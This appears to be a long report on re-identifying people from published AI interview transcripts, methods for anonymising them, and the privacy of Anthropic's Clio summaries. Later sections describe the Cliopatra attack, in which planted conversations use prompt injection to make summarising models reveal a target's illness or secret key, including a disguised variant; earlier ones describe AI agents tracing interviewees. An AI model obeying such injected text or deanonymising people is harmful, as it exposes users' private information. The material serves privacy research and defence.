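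A spokesperson later gave Northeastern University a similar account, saying that participants had known their answers would become public and that Anthropic had not attributed any answer to an individual. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity, which implies that the company did not think participants in this study expected it.

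Li argues that participants may reasonably have expected anonymity. She quotes the script for the general workforce interviews, in which Claude told people their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". The scientists she identified belonged to a different group, and she does not show that Claude gave them the same assurance. Anthropic had not disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders could not check what either group agreed to before the interview began.

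Both accounts can be accurate. Anthropic kept its promise in the narrow sense that it never attached a name to a transcript. But a participant could easily have understood the promise to mean that nobody would find out who they were, and agreeing to publish an interview without a name is different from agreeing to be identified. The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow. A scientist who followed it would have had to avoid answering Claude's opening question, and few people in 2025 would have known that describing a project could reveal as much as giving a name. Whether consent given on those terms is valid is a question for research ethics and privacy law.

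The redaction may have made the misunderstanding worse, because removing some details made the transcripts look safer than they were. If participants had given up their anonymity, there was little reason to remove anything. After Li's emails, Anthropic changed the dataset's description to make clear that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts. This helped people who downloaded the data, but participants had no particular reason to look at that page. Li reports that Anthropic had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

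### What exposure could cost a participant

Li describes several ways people could be harmed, though she does not report that anyone was. The most basic is unexpected exposure. Many people hide how they use AI, and some may be distressed if others find out. Anthropic's own results support this, since 69% of the general workforce group mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker who had heard a colleague say they hated AI told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process".

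Participants could also lose standing with their peers. Some scientists admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and a reader who knew their names might check their papers for mistakes. Others criticised colleagues or collaborators, or seemed to depend on them to catch errors introduced by the AI. A few described uses that an employer, journal or conference might forbid, such as giving research data to an outside AI service or using AI to draft a paper. Li calls this last harm more speculative because the transcripts do not show which rules applied.

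A wrong match, like the two that Lermen and colleagues rejected, could cause the same harms to someone who never gave an interview.

Li expects the risk to grow, because some participants described work they had not yet published. In the seventh case, which she rejected, the main project was probably still under review. Her agent still found earlier papers that led up to it, written by mostly the same authors, and the project will be easy to find once it is published. Better models with access to paywalled articles or internal databases could find more matches.

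### Later interviews and the state of the dataset

Anthropic was already interviewing a much larger group when Li wrote to the company. On the day it released the transcripts, it had opened a week-long study to Claude users, and 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked about the hopes behind their answers. These answers are less likely to lead a reader to a published paper, but they are more intimate and include accounts of bereavement, illness and war.

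Anthropic handled these interviews more cautiously. It told participants beforehand that it might publish their responses with personally identifying information removed. It de-identified the responses before a small team of researchers analysed them, and staff checked each quotation again before publication. The report, published on 18 March 2026, gives statistics and short quotations, which are usually labelled with an occupation and a country. In several quotations, editors replaced a diagnosis with a vaguer phrase in brackets.

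A short quotation contains far fewer clues than a transcript, but some quotations are still distinctive. One comes from an entrepreneur in Chile who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years before turning to AI. People who know him could probably recognise him, although they would learn little that was private. The more sensitive quotations tend to have broader labels, such as "Grad student, United States".

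Anthropic still holds the full interviews. Under the terms for December 2025 sessions, it may store them for up to five years, and it separates responses from the user's email address or other account identifier when its product and research staff read them. The interviews are therefore pseudonymised rather than anonymised. If the user had turned on Claude's memory feature, Claude could draw on their earlier conversations during the interview.

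For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's permission to publish de-identified responses and share study data depends, "where applicable", on choices participants make during the session. This could be an improvement on the first release if participants can refuse publication and still take part in the research, but Anthropic does not list the choices in its explanation of the terms.

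Anthropic's terms also let it share more than it may publish. It promises to de-identify the responses it publishes, but its definition of the study data it may share includes account data, timestamps and session identifiers. Anthropic may well remove these before sharing, though the terms do not require it to. It may analyse one person's answers from several studies together, which creates a longer record of that person and makes it more important to control who can read it. Anthropic's supplemental privacy policy also allows it to use study data to train models.

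Anthropic has continued to study personal subjects. In March it announced a smaller interview study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December and covering about 2,000 Claude users, appears to be the result. How people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. The most direct way to study such links is to combine what people report about their lives with records of how they use Claude, which the March terms allow in aggregated form.

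The original 1,250 transcripts appear to still be in circulation. Li and colleagues used the full set in a May 2026 paper, and Wen and Li used it again in October. Wen and Li told Anthropic about their matches and did not publish the names. Anthropic could still withdraw the dataset, which would make it harder for a curious colleague to find, but people who have already downloaded the transcripts could keep searching them with newer models.

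## Can a transcript be rewritten so that its speaker cannot be found?

Anthropic removed some details from its 1,250 transcripts, and researchers still traced some of the speakers. Heavier editing would have protected more of them, but it would also have removed some of what made the transcripts worth publishing. Suppose the invented vet had taken part in a similar study and told the interviewer:

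> I'm Ruth Calder, one of three vets in Port Ellery. For six years I've tracked liver fluke in the sheep on our salt marsh, and last spring I gave a talk about it in Leeds. Claude tidies my slides, but I check every dose myself, because it once gave me the cattle dose for a ewe.

Someone studying AI at work would find the last sentence most useful, because it shows what she hands over to the AI, what she keeps for herself, and which mistake made her careful. The earlier sentences explain how she was able to catch that mistake, but they also identify her.

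### Deleting names and masking entities

The lightest edit deletes direct identifiers. Deleting the name "Ruth Calder" removes nothing the researcher needs, but the transcript still shows that the speaker is a vet in Port Ellery who studies liver fluke. The town has only three vets, and anyone can look up which of them studies it.

A stronger edit masks all *named entities*, which are the names of people, places, organisations and products, usually along with dates. Software finds them and puts a label in place of each one:

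> I'm [person], one of three vets in [place]. For six years I've tracked liver fluke in the sheep on our salt marsh, and [date] I gave a talk about it in [place]. [Product] tidies my slides, but I check every dose myself, because it once gave me the cattle dose for a ewe.

The researcher can no longer tell which AI system made the mistake or where the vet works, but almost everything else remains, including the liver fluke, the salt marsh and the talk, which a search engine could match to a conference programme. Li and colleagues report that publishers of large public chat collections have commonly relied on this kind of masking. However, Ko and colleagues found that agents could trace some redacted records of people's conversations with AI to specific individuals.

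### A test with known speakers

Outsiders cannot measure exactly how well masking would have protected Anthropic's interviewees, because they do not know who the interviewees are. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interview transcripts about real people. They started with a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions, and gathered facts from the web pages these people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then used these facts to write an interview for each person, with eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. Wen and Li checked the transcripts and removed all personal names, including those of colleagues. Thirty evaluators who tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

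The researchers then told 15 configurations of AI models to identify the speakers, and blocked search results from the original forum. The five best configurations each named the right person for 47% to 48% of the transcripts. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without search, so an attacker could identify some people even without an internet connection.

For attackers that could search, the hard part was finding the right page. Once the target's name appeared in a search result, all but one configuration identified the person in more than 88% of cases. But even the best searcher found the name for only 53.3% of transcripts. An edit that makes the right page harder to find should therefore help a great deal.

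These rates do not apply to the general public, since everyone in AgentDoxx had chosen to put personal facts online. Within this group, the attackers confidently identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. In the real Anthropic transcripts, Wen and Li could confirm matches for 3.4% of speakers.

To compare defences, they took 143 transcripts whose speakers at least one attacker had already identified, edited the transcripts in several ways, and ran twelve attackers again.

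| Edit | Average success of the twelve attackers | Success of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask entities and paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remove the kinds of passage that helped earlier attackers | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace facts with plausible false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the masked transcripts. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 85.3% by itself, so the share for all twelve attackers together may be higher. But the sample excludes transcripts that no attacker could identify before masking. Attackers had identified 506 of the full 822, so probably closer to half of the whole collection remains identifiable after masking.

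Masking named entities did little because it changed only 0.42% of the characters. It misses phrases like "the sheep on our salt marsh", which contain no named entity. Removing identifying passages worked better. The researchers trained a small model to find these passages by recognising wording like that which had helped attackers find other speakers.

Replacing facts with false ones worked about as well, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. This method also damages the research. If an editor changes the vet's subject from liver fluke to foot rot, a reader may draw false conclusions about her work, and an attacker may wrongly identify the speaker as a vet who does study foot rot.

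On the unedited transcripts, Wen and Li's instruction not to identify anyone reduced average success to 21.6%, lower than any of the edits did, but it mostly changed what the models wrote in their answers. Under this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, yet its searches retrieved it for 62% of the transcripts. Of the models' answers that withheld a name, 58% still described distinguishing details, such as the person's job and institution.

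### Generalising details and rewriting against an attacker

An editor who generalises keeps each kind of fact but makes it less specific:

> I'm a vet in a coastal town. I've studied a disease in livestock for several years and given a talk about it. I use an AI tool to tidy my slides, but I check every dose myself because it once gave me the dose for a different species.

After the rewrite, a reader can still see that the vet used their expertise to catch the error, but can no longer judge how dangerous the error was. It is also hard to know how much detail to remove, because there may be only a few vets in coastal towns who have given talks on livestock disease.

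An editor can use a second model to find details that still give the speaker away. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model guess personal facts from a text while another rewrote the phrases that led to those guesses. After three rounds, the guesses were right 45.3% of the time, down from 66.3%. However, the guessing model could not search the web, and the test measured how well it inferred personal facts, which is easier than finding a person's name.

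In May 2026, Li and colleagues adapted this approach to attackers that can search the web. Their method, AURA, first has a search agent try to identify the speaker. A model then uses the agent's evidence to list the kinds of detail that gave the person away, such as a research area or a set of software tools, and adds them to a standard list that includes age, location and occupation. The guessing and rewriting then run for up to five rounds, stopping early if the attacker can infer nothing on the list.

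AURA then compares the rewritten text with the original to see which phrases had to change. It restores everything else word for word and writes four alternative sets of replacements for those phrases. One model scores each version for what it reveals and another for the research value it loses, and AURA gives priority to privacy when it chooses. The vet's passage might become:

> I work in animal health and do some research alongside my practice. I use an AI tool to tidy my slides, but I check every dose myself because it once gave me one that didn't apply.

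The rewritten transcript still shows the habit of checking doses. However, a researcher comparing professions might not learn that the speaker is a vet, and a researcher studying AI errors would learn little about the error in this one.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic transcripts they had already traced to a person or small group. The ranges below cover three attackers: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

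| Edit | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Research value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask named entities | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by the 2024 method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using the evidence from web searches | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

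The researchers measured research value by pairing facts about each speaker's background with facts about how that person used AI. A pair counted as kept only if a model could recover both facts from the rewritten text. AURA kept about 97% of the facts about AI use but only 70% to 75% of those about background, so it mainly harms comparisons between kinds of people. The 2024 method is less precise. In the researchers' example, it described a caterer who teaches cooking as someone who works "in services", while AURA kept the catering and the cooking.

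Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. Human reviewers judged that 16 of 122 rewritten passages contained something false. Readers who have only the published version cannot tell which ones.

AURA is the best of these methods for anyone who needs readable transcripts, but a re-identification rate of seven speakers in 53 (13%) is still a real risk. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The three attackers were also weaker than the best models available by late 2026, and Wen and Li did not test AURA. One method in the study, which changes words at random under a mathematical privacy guarantee, defeated all three attackers. At its strictest setting, the judging model could recover none of the facts.

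A web search is also a poor test of whether a colleague or relative would recognise a story. *Anonpsy* (2026) addresses this risk for psychiatric case histories. Raters scored each rewritten case from 1 to 5, where 3 or above meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link it to a patient. Ordinary rewrites by a model averaged 2.80, and rewrites by Anonpsy's more structured method averaged 1.54.

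### Replacing transcripts with synthetic ones

A developer could also publish no real transcripts at all and have a model invent some:

> I'm a pharmacist in a market town. I let an AI draft leaflets for patients, but I work out children's doses myself, because it once gave me the adult dose.

Nobody can find this speaker, because she doesn't exist. For the same reason, her account is no evidence of how pharmacists use AI.

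Synthetic transcripts are most useful for testing tools, where the tester needs to know the right answers or cannot ethically use real interviews. Examples include AgentDoxx and *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), which tests how well models sort interview responses into themes. The latter used 150 synthetic transcripts because people in humanitarian crises had agreed to be interviewed about their needs, not to help evaluate AI. Experienced field researchers reviewed the transcripts over nine rounds until they seemed realistic. Even so, according to the study, real interviews may contain more dialect, translation errors and emotional complexity, so a tool could do worse on them.

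Synthetic answers are much weaker evidence about what people think or do. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared answers from six models with real responses to the World Values Survey in four countries. More than 94% of the models' answers differed statistically from the human ones, and in most cases a random sample of two people was more reliable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that synthetic respondents are too consistent with themselves and vary too little. Researchers studying usage data often most want to find unusual uses of AI, which a model that produces typical answers would tend to leave out.

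A developer could get closer to real usage by generating synthetic transcripts from real ones, but facts about real people might carry over. AgentDoxx shows that models can identify people from synthetic transcripts. The best models identified nearly half the subjects of its interviews, even though the interviews contained nothing the subjects had actually said. Wen and Li have withheld the transcripts to prevent misuse. Differential privacy can limit how much any one real transcript influences the synthetic ones, with some loss of accuracy.

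### Why did hospital letters look so much safer?

A September 2026 study seems to contradict these results. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested pseudonymisation, which here means replacing names and other identifiers with realistic false ones or labels. They combined 13 detectors and replaced anything that any of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, the detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person. Maier (2026) wrote in a newsletter article of the same title that, with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe", although most of the article qualifies this claim.

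Finding names is a different task from protecting people. Wen and Li removed every personal name from AgentDoxx before the first attack, so even perfect name detection would only bring other transcripts to the point where their attackers started. Maier advises spending on finding more identifiers, because "the leak is the identifier you failed to find". That is sensible for names, but a name detector would not flag the vet's salt marsh.

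The attackers differed too. Those in the hospital test did not search the web. One attack guessed real names from how often each false name appeared, and another compared the words around a person in different letters. The word-comparison attack identified nobody, and a trained version got about one query in 138 right, which is no better than guessing. But even before the names were replaced, the same attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time, partly because discharge letters describe everyone in similar words. Maier and colleagues attribute the near-zero result more to the letters than to the protection.

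Their test on workplace e-mails is better evidence. Pseudonymisation reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 0.9%, or to 3.9% for a trained attacker. To do this, it also changed more than a third of the words that were not identifiers, which would make an interview hard to use.

In a third attack, a language model had to choose the right person from ten names. On court judgments, it succeeded 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% when the names were replaced with labels, and 11% when they were replaced with false names, compared with 10% for random guessing. The model may have remembered some of these public cases, and the false names seem to have misled it. False names are therefore probably better than labels if an editor is replacing names anyway, provided readers know about the substitution.

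The result also depended on the choice of text and on what counted as an identifier. The letters came from a collection that was already de-identified, so the researchers had to insert invented names, and they chose to leave dates unchanged. Yet *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child with cancer. *Morpheus* (2026) also shows how definitions affect scores. An earlier system had removed 99.2% of identifying characters from German clinical letters, but its developers counted only details such as the patient's name, birth date and address. When Morpheus' developers tested their system on Greek records, 94% of the identifiers it missed were dates of care or names of institutions, which the earlier count left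 out.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Pseudonymisation probably protects patients well against someone who has only the letters, because patients seldom publish matching accounts of their treatment, but it protects much less well against a web search when the text describes public work. Chatbot conversations can resemble either kind of text. The vet's conversation combines the two, because her talk is easy to find online and she would want to hide her question about levodopa.

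### Letting interviewees edit their own words

So far, the researcher or a model has edited the transcript. The interviewee has an advantage over both because she knows which details are distinctive in her field and which ones she would hate a colleague to read.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested this with 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit their transcripts freely. A second group could edit with help from a model that highlighted personal details and offered to replace each with a label or a vaguer phrase. A third group could not edit.

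People with AI suggestions removed 41.2% of the identifying details. People who edited without suggestions added 2.6% more, because they mostly corrected typos or expanded their answers. Both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so an edit box alone may reassure people without protecting them. The quality of answers did not differ significantly between the three groups, which suggests companies have little reason to refuse interviewees this option.

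However, the study counted identifying details and did not test whether anyone could find the speakers. The results for masking show that removing many identifiers can still leave a person easy to identify. The people who revealed the most also removed the smallest share. The top quarter started with about 13 details each and removed 36% of them, while the bottom quarter removed 62%. The model looked for a fixed list of categories such as names, employers and places, so it would probably have flagged Port Ellery and missed the liver fluke. One improvement would be to run an attack like AURA's on the transcript and show the interviewee the results before she decides what to publish. The study also covered only one moderately sensitive topic, and people might edit differently after describing an illness.

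### Published transcripts face later attackers

AgentDoxx gives some idea of how quickly a transcript that looks safe can become unsafe. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the speakers in the masked sample. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison exaggerates the pace of progress because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. But a developer who had used it to test the masked transcripts in 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk they would pose a year later.

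An earlier privacy tool failed because of the same problem. Some people alter their photos slightly before posting them so that facial recognition systems will misidentify the people in them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a person alters a photo once, but the alteration has to fool every later model. A company that has copied the photos can wait for a better model, and so can someone who has downloaded a rewritten transcript.

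Passing a test against today's best attacker is therefore necessary for a permanent release, but not enough. Li and colleagues recommend testing against several attackers and telling participants about the risk that remains. An editor can also generalise details that no current attacker has managed to use, but this makes the transcripts less useful for research, and nobody knows how much extra generalising is enough. A developer that keeps the transcripts on its own servers can repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears, and withdraw any transcripts that fail before an outsider tries the same attack.

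## Do summaries of grouped conversations protect the people in them?

A developer can keep every transcript on its own servers and still publish what it learns from them. Anthropic does this with Clio, which produces descriptions and counts of grouped conversations. Anthropic's own tests in 2024 found no private information in the descriptions. In March 2026, outside researchers reported that someone who plants conversations in the data can make a copy of Clio reveal a stranger's illness. The researchers and Anthropic disagree about whether anyone could do this to the real system.

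### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose the invented vet asked Claude about her talk, her levodopa and her business partners, and a research study randomly sampled her conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe what would happen to it next.

First, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, which Anthropic calls *facets*. A simple program can answer some of them, such as how many messages there were. For open questions, such as what the user wanted, the model writes up to two sentences and is told to leave out identifying information and all proper nouns. For the vet, it might leave out the name of her port and write: "The user asked for help outlining a talk about a parasite in livestock and for advice on when to take a medication."

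Clio then turns this answer into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm divides all the embeddings in the sample into a preset number of *clusters*. K-means starts with that many centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average position of its conversations. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The results will probably leave out the levodopa if the vet's conversation is grouped with other requests for help with scientific talks, or the sheep if it is grouped with questions about medicines.

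Next, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account limit is needed because one person might have hundreds of similar conversations. A larger Claude model then reads 50 of the answers in each remaining cluster, plus 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. The vet's cluster might be titled "Help prepare presentations on animal health research".

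Finally, a model audits the description by rating it from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the cluster if the score is 1 or 2. A score of 3 is acceptable and means the text might narrow the possible subjects to a few thousand people.

This process discards a lot of detail. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user in that collection had asked how to make a father character for a Minecraft mod. An analyst would see that conversation only as part of a group labeled "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". In 2024, Anthropic estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

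### What should each layer catch?

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of privacy protection: the instructions to the first model, the minimum cluster size, similar instructions to the model that writes the descriptions, and the audit. They define private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

The first layer should remove direct identifiers, but it leaves many quasi-identifiers in place because researchers studying how people use Claude may need to know that someone was preparing a talk about livestock. The minimum cluster size should deal with those. If hardly anyone else asks about parasites in livestock, the vet's conversation will either join a broader cluster or be left out, for much the same reason that statistical agencies withhold small counts.

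The last two layers should catch details that got past the first model and ended up in a large cluster. It is unclear how the third layer works in practice. Tamkin and colleagues say that the model writing the descriptions is instructed to omit private information, but the prompt they published for that step contains no such instruction. The prompt has a space for requirements that vary between studies, so the instruction may go there.

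A minimum size cannot catch such details by itself. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) showed this with a simpler system than Clio. Mehta planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and had a program summarise each cluster by quoting examples from it. The strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. They disappeared when Mehta withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier, but these measures also removed 41% of the clusters. The result somewhat overstates how well the measures work, because the deletion step included patterns that matched the planted strings. Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them, which should make accidental leaks of this kind much rarer.

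Tamkin and colleagues did not try to prove that Clio protects privacy, because they thought formal guarantees were difficult to apply to rich text. One such guarantee, *k-anonymity*, requires every released record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. An agency can check this in a table by counting matching rows, but a written description has no columns to match, and a model might include almost any detail from any conversation. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, is also hard to establish when nobody can calculate how the wording would have changed without that person's data.

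*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity and argues that it may not hold if the model changes, because it depends on how well a particular model follows instructions. The system presented in *Urania*, built at Google, offers differential privacy. Google has since used it on real Gemini conversations for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

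### What did Anthropic's 2024 tests show?

Anthropic tested whether Clio describes conversations accurately and, separately, whether it exposes anyone.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. The team also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found that 96% of the short summaries were accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out part of a long conversation.

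These results concern only topics. Anthropic warned in 2026 against citing them to support clusters based on Claude's judgement of its own behaviour or of a user's emotions. It also said two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

To test privacy, the team had the auditing model rate the text from 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the short answers and none of the cluster descriptions. Almost all the descriptions scored 5, and a few scored 4. To check the auditor, the team gave it 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details such as names, addresses or financial information. It classified 98% of them correctly.

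This is good evidence that private details rarely reach an analyst by accident, but the sample was small. Tamkin and colleagues assumed 100 conversations per cluster when they estimated Clio's costs. At that size, 5,000 conversations would make 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in 50 clusters cannot rule out a leak rate of one cluster in 20. Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot used about 50 times as many conversations.

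The test also covered only accidental leaks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that identifying details might get through several layers at once, or that a cluster might reveal something sensitive about a community, but they did not consider that somebody might try to cause a leak.

### Finding misuse that no single chat reveals

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. The spam network it banned consisted of many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they formed a large, suspicious cluster. Clio also led investigators to accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and to others reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some conversations that a search for matching text would have missed.

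Anthropic staff have used Clio when they did not know exactly what to look for, such as after the company released a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. They also used it to check their other safety filters. Those filters often wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio is much less useful for finding a single dangerous conversation, because it looks for patterns across many.

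Clio's safety searches lack some of the protections that Anthropic tested. Tamkin and colleagues switched off the minimum cluster size and the audit for these searches, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic tells users about this and calls it a different version of Clio. Investigators could hardly ban a spam network without tracing accounts, but the missing protections mean that the reassuring results from 2024 apply only to research.

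Research can also contribute to enforcement. Anthropic passes grouped results to its safety team when a study turns up violations, according to the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

### An attack with planted conversations

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests what happens when someone deliberately tries to cause a leak. The attacker is an outsider who wants to know what illness a particular person has discussed with Claude. The attacker knows the person's age, sex and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media, and can read the cluster descriptions that the company publishes.

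The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations that resemble the vet's, so that Clio groups them together. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make Clio's models include the illness in the cluster's description, a technique called *prompt injection*. A minimum cluster size offers little protection because the attacker's conversations count toward it, and the vet could be the only real person in a cluster that appears to contain dozens.

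The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, which they built from the published prompts, rather than the live system. They ran the copy on 1,000 WildChat conversations, adding one invented medical conversation as the target each time. Claude wrote the 100 targets from synthetic patient records. Each target stated the person's age, sex, symptoms and illness, and the attacker had a list of the possible illnesses. The team repeated the experiment with four families of models running the copy.

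| Models running the copy | Share of targets for which the attacker named an illness | Precision | Share correct if the attacker always guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

In the middle two columns, the attacker gives an answer only when a description clearly supplies one. The last column shows a stronger attacker, a model that interprets the descriptions and guesses when they don't help. Some of those guesses would have been right without any help from the descriptions, since a model that saw only the age, sex and symptom named the correct illness 22% of the time.

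Annamalai and colleagues report success in "up to 65%" of cases, which is the result for Qwen. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the 17% result for Claude is a better guide to Clio. The perfect precision for Claude is based on only 17 answers, so the true figure could be as low as about 80%. But there is good reason to expect few errors, because the planted conversations do not name an illness, so any illness in the description probably came from the target.

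### Why did the layers fail together?

The first model left in much of the information the attacker needed. When Claude ran the copy, its short answers gave the illness for 49% of the targets, the sex for 53% and the age for 22%. These figures are not comparable with the 1.5% in Anthropic's test, which counted text that could identify a person or a small group. A sentence about a 47-year-old man with lung cancer would not count, because it fits thousands of people.

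The audit did no better, flagging none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers' attack had confidently extracted an illness. The extractions used the four model families and assumed that the attacker knew five symptoms. More than half of the descriptions received the audit's top score of 5. Using a stronger Claude model as the auditor did not help. The reasons given in the audits were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and sex were common details.

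The auditor arguably followed its instructions correctly. Its only input is the description, which doesn't show that one person wrote all but one of the underlying conversations, or what that person already knew about the target. A better model would have the same problem unless its input also showed which accounts the conversations came from. The 98% accuracy from 2024 is consistent with this failure because the examples in that test contained private details that were visible in the text.

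Annamalai and colleagues expected some disagreement about whether an age and an illness count as private information, so they ran another test in which the target asked for help with an app and gave a company name and a secret access key. The attacker, who knew the company and the type of app but could not have guessed the key, recovered it in 56% of cases when Claude ran the copy. However, the invented requests asked for the company name and the key to appear exactly as written, which may have helped them remain after the first step.

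The copy may also have been weaker than the real system. It used the published prompt for writing descriptions, which contains no privacy instruction. If Anthropic adds one, the experiment left out part of a privacy layer. One of the researchers, Kairouz, also works at Google and helped develop Urania, a rival approach.

Even so, the experiment shows that these layers can all fail at once. Tamkin and colleagues had argued that several imperfect layers would together reduce errors to undetectable levels. Layering works best if the layers fail independently, but an attacker can design conversations to get past all of them. The experiment does not show that anyone has extracted private information from Anthropic's own system.

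### Does the attack work on larger samples?

The attack succeeds much less often as the number of conversations grows. When Claude ran the copy, an attacker who knew five symptoms named an illness for 26% of targets with 1,000 WildChat conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. In a larger sample, the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's.

With 100,000 conversations, the 2% is two targets out of 100, and both answers were correct. Annamalai and colleagues regard this as a serious breach, because a system that promises privacy to everyone should not expose even a few people with certainty. This is a reasonable standard for a privacy claim. The downward trend also matters to a user deciding whether to worry, and it would probably continue at the size of Anthropic's real studies.

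### Could anyone do this to the real system?

Anthropic considered planted conversations in the threat model it published in August 2026. It called the attack possible, but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker would not know what question the researchers were asking or which dates they were sampling, because Anthropic publishes the dates only after a study. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to be drawn into a random sample of Claude's enormous traffic, group together closely enough to meet the minimums, and pass automated and human review.

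The experiment left out most of these obstacles.

| Condition | In the experiment | In Anthropic's research studies |
|---|---|---|
| Target's conversation | Always in the data | In the data only if sampled |
| Planted conversations | All in the data | In the data only if sampled |
| Size of the sample | 1,000 to 100,000 | About 250,000 for each 2026 pilot study |
| Minimum cluster size | Counted conversations | Counts conversations and separate accounts |
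| Target's wording | Invented, with every relevant detail stated | Real and varied |
| Human review | None | Staff read every description in the pilot |

Random sampling is probably the strongest of Anthropic's defences. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as many conversations, but the target's own conversation would be no more likely to be sampled. Sampling gives less protection to someone who discusses an illness with Claude every day than to someone who mentioned it once.

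Planting many extra conversations can also work against the attacker, because the model that writes the description reads only some of the cluster and may miss the target's.

Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations, but they cite an Anthropic report on misuse to argue that malicious users already do this routinely. The spam networks found with Clio offer some support to both sides, because they show that outsiders do run many accounts that send similar conversations and that Anthropic sometimes notices.

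Secrecy about the question and the dates is a weaker defence. Annamalai and colleagues argue that if outside researchers get access, some people, including the researchers' acquaintances, will have both the knowledge and a motive to plant conversations. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not a researcher who does both and would therefore already know the question.

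In the 2026 pilot, the partnerships began in February and the conversations came from April and May. Partners who guessed the dates could therefore have planted conversations during those months, although there is no sign that any did. Anthropic could easily prevent this by sampling only conversations that took place before it first discussed a study with outsiders.

It is unclear how much human review would help. The researchers built a disguised version of the attack that produces harmless-looking descriptions. With Claude running the copy, only about 15% of these descriptions mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms, compared with all of them in the ordinary version. The disguised attack still named an illness almost as often as the ordinary one. However, the researchers did not show the descriptions to human reviewers, and a reviewer who knows about the attack might suspect an oddly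 specific cluster.

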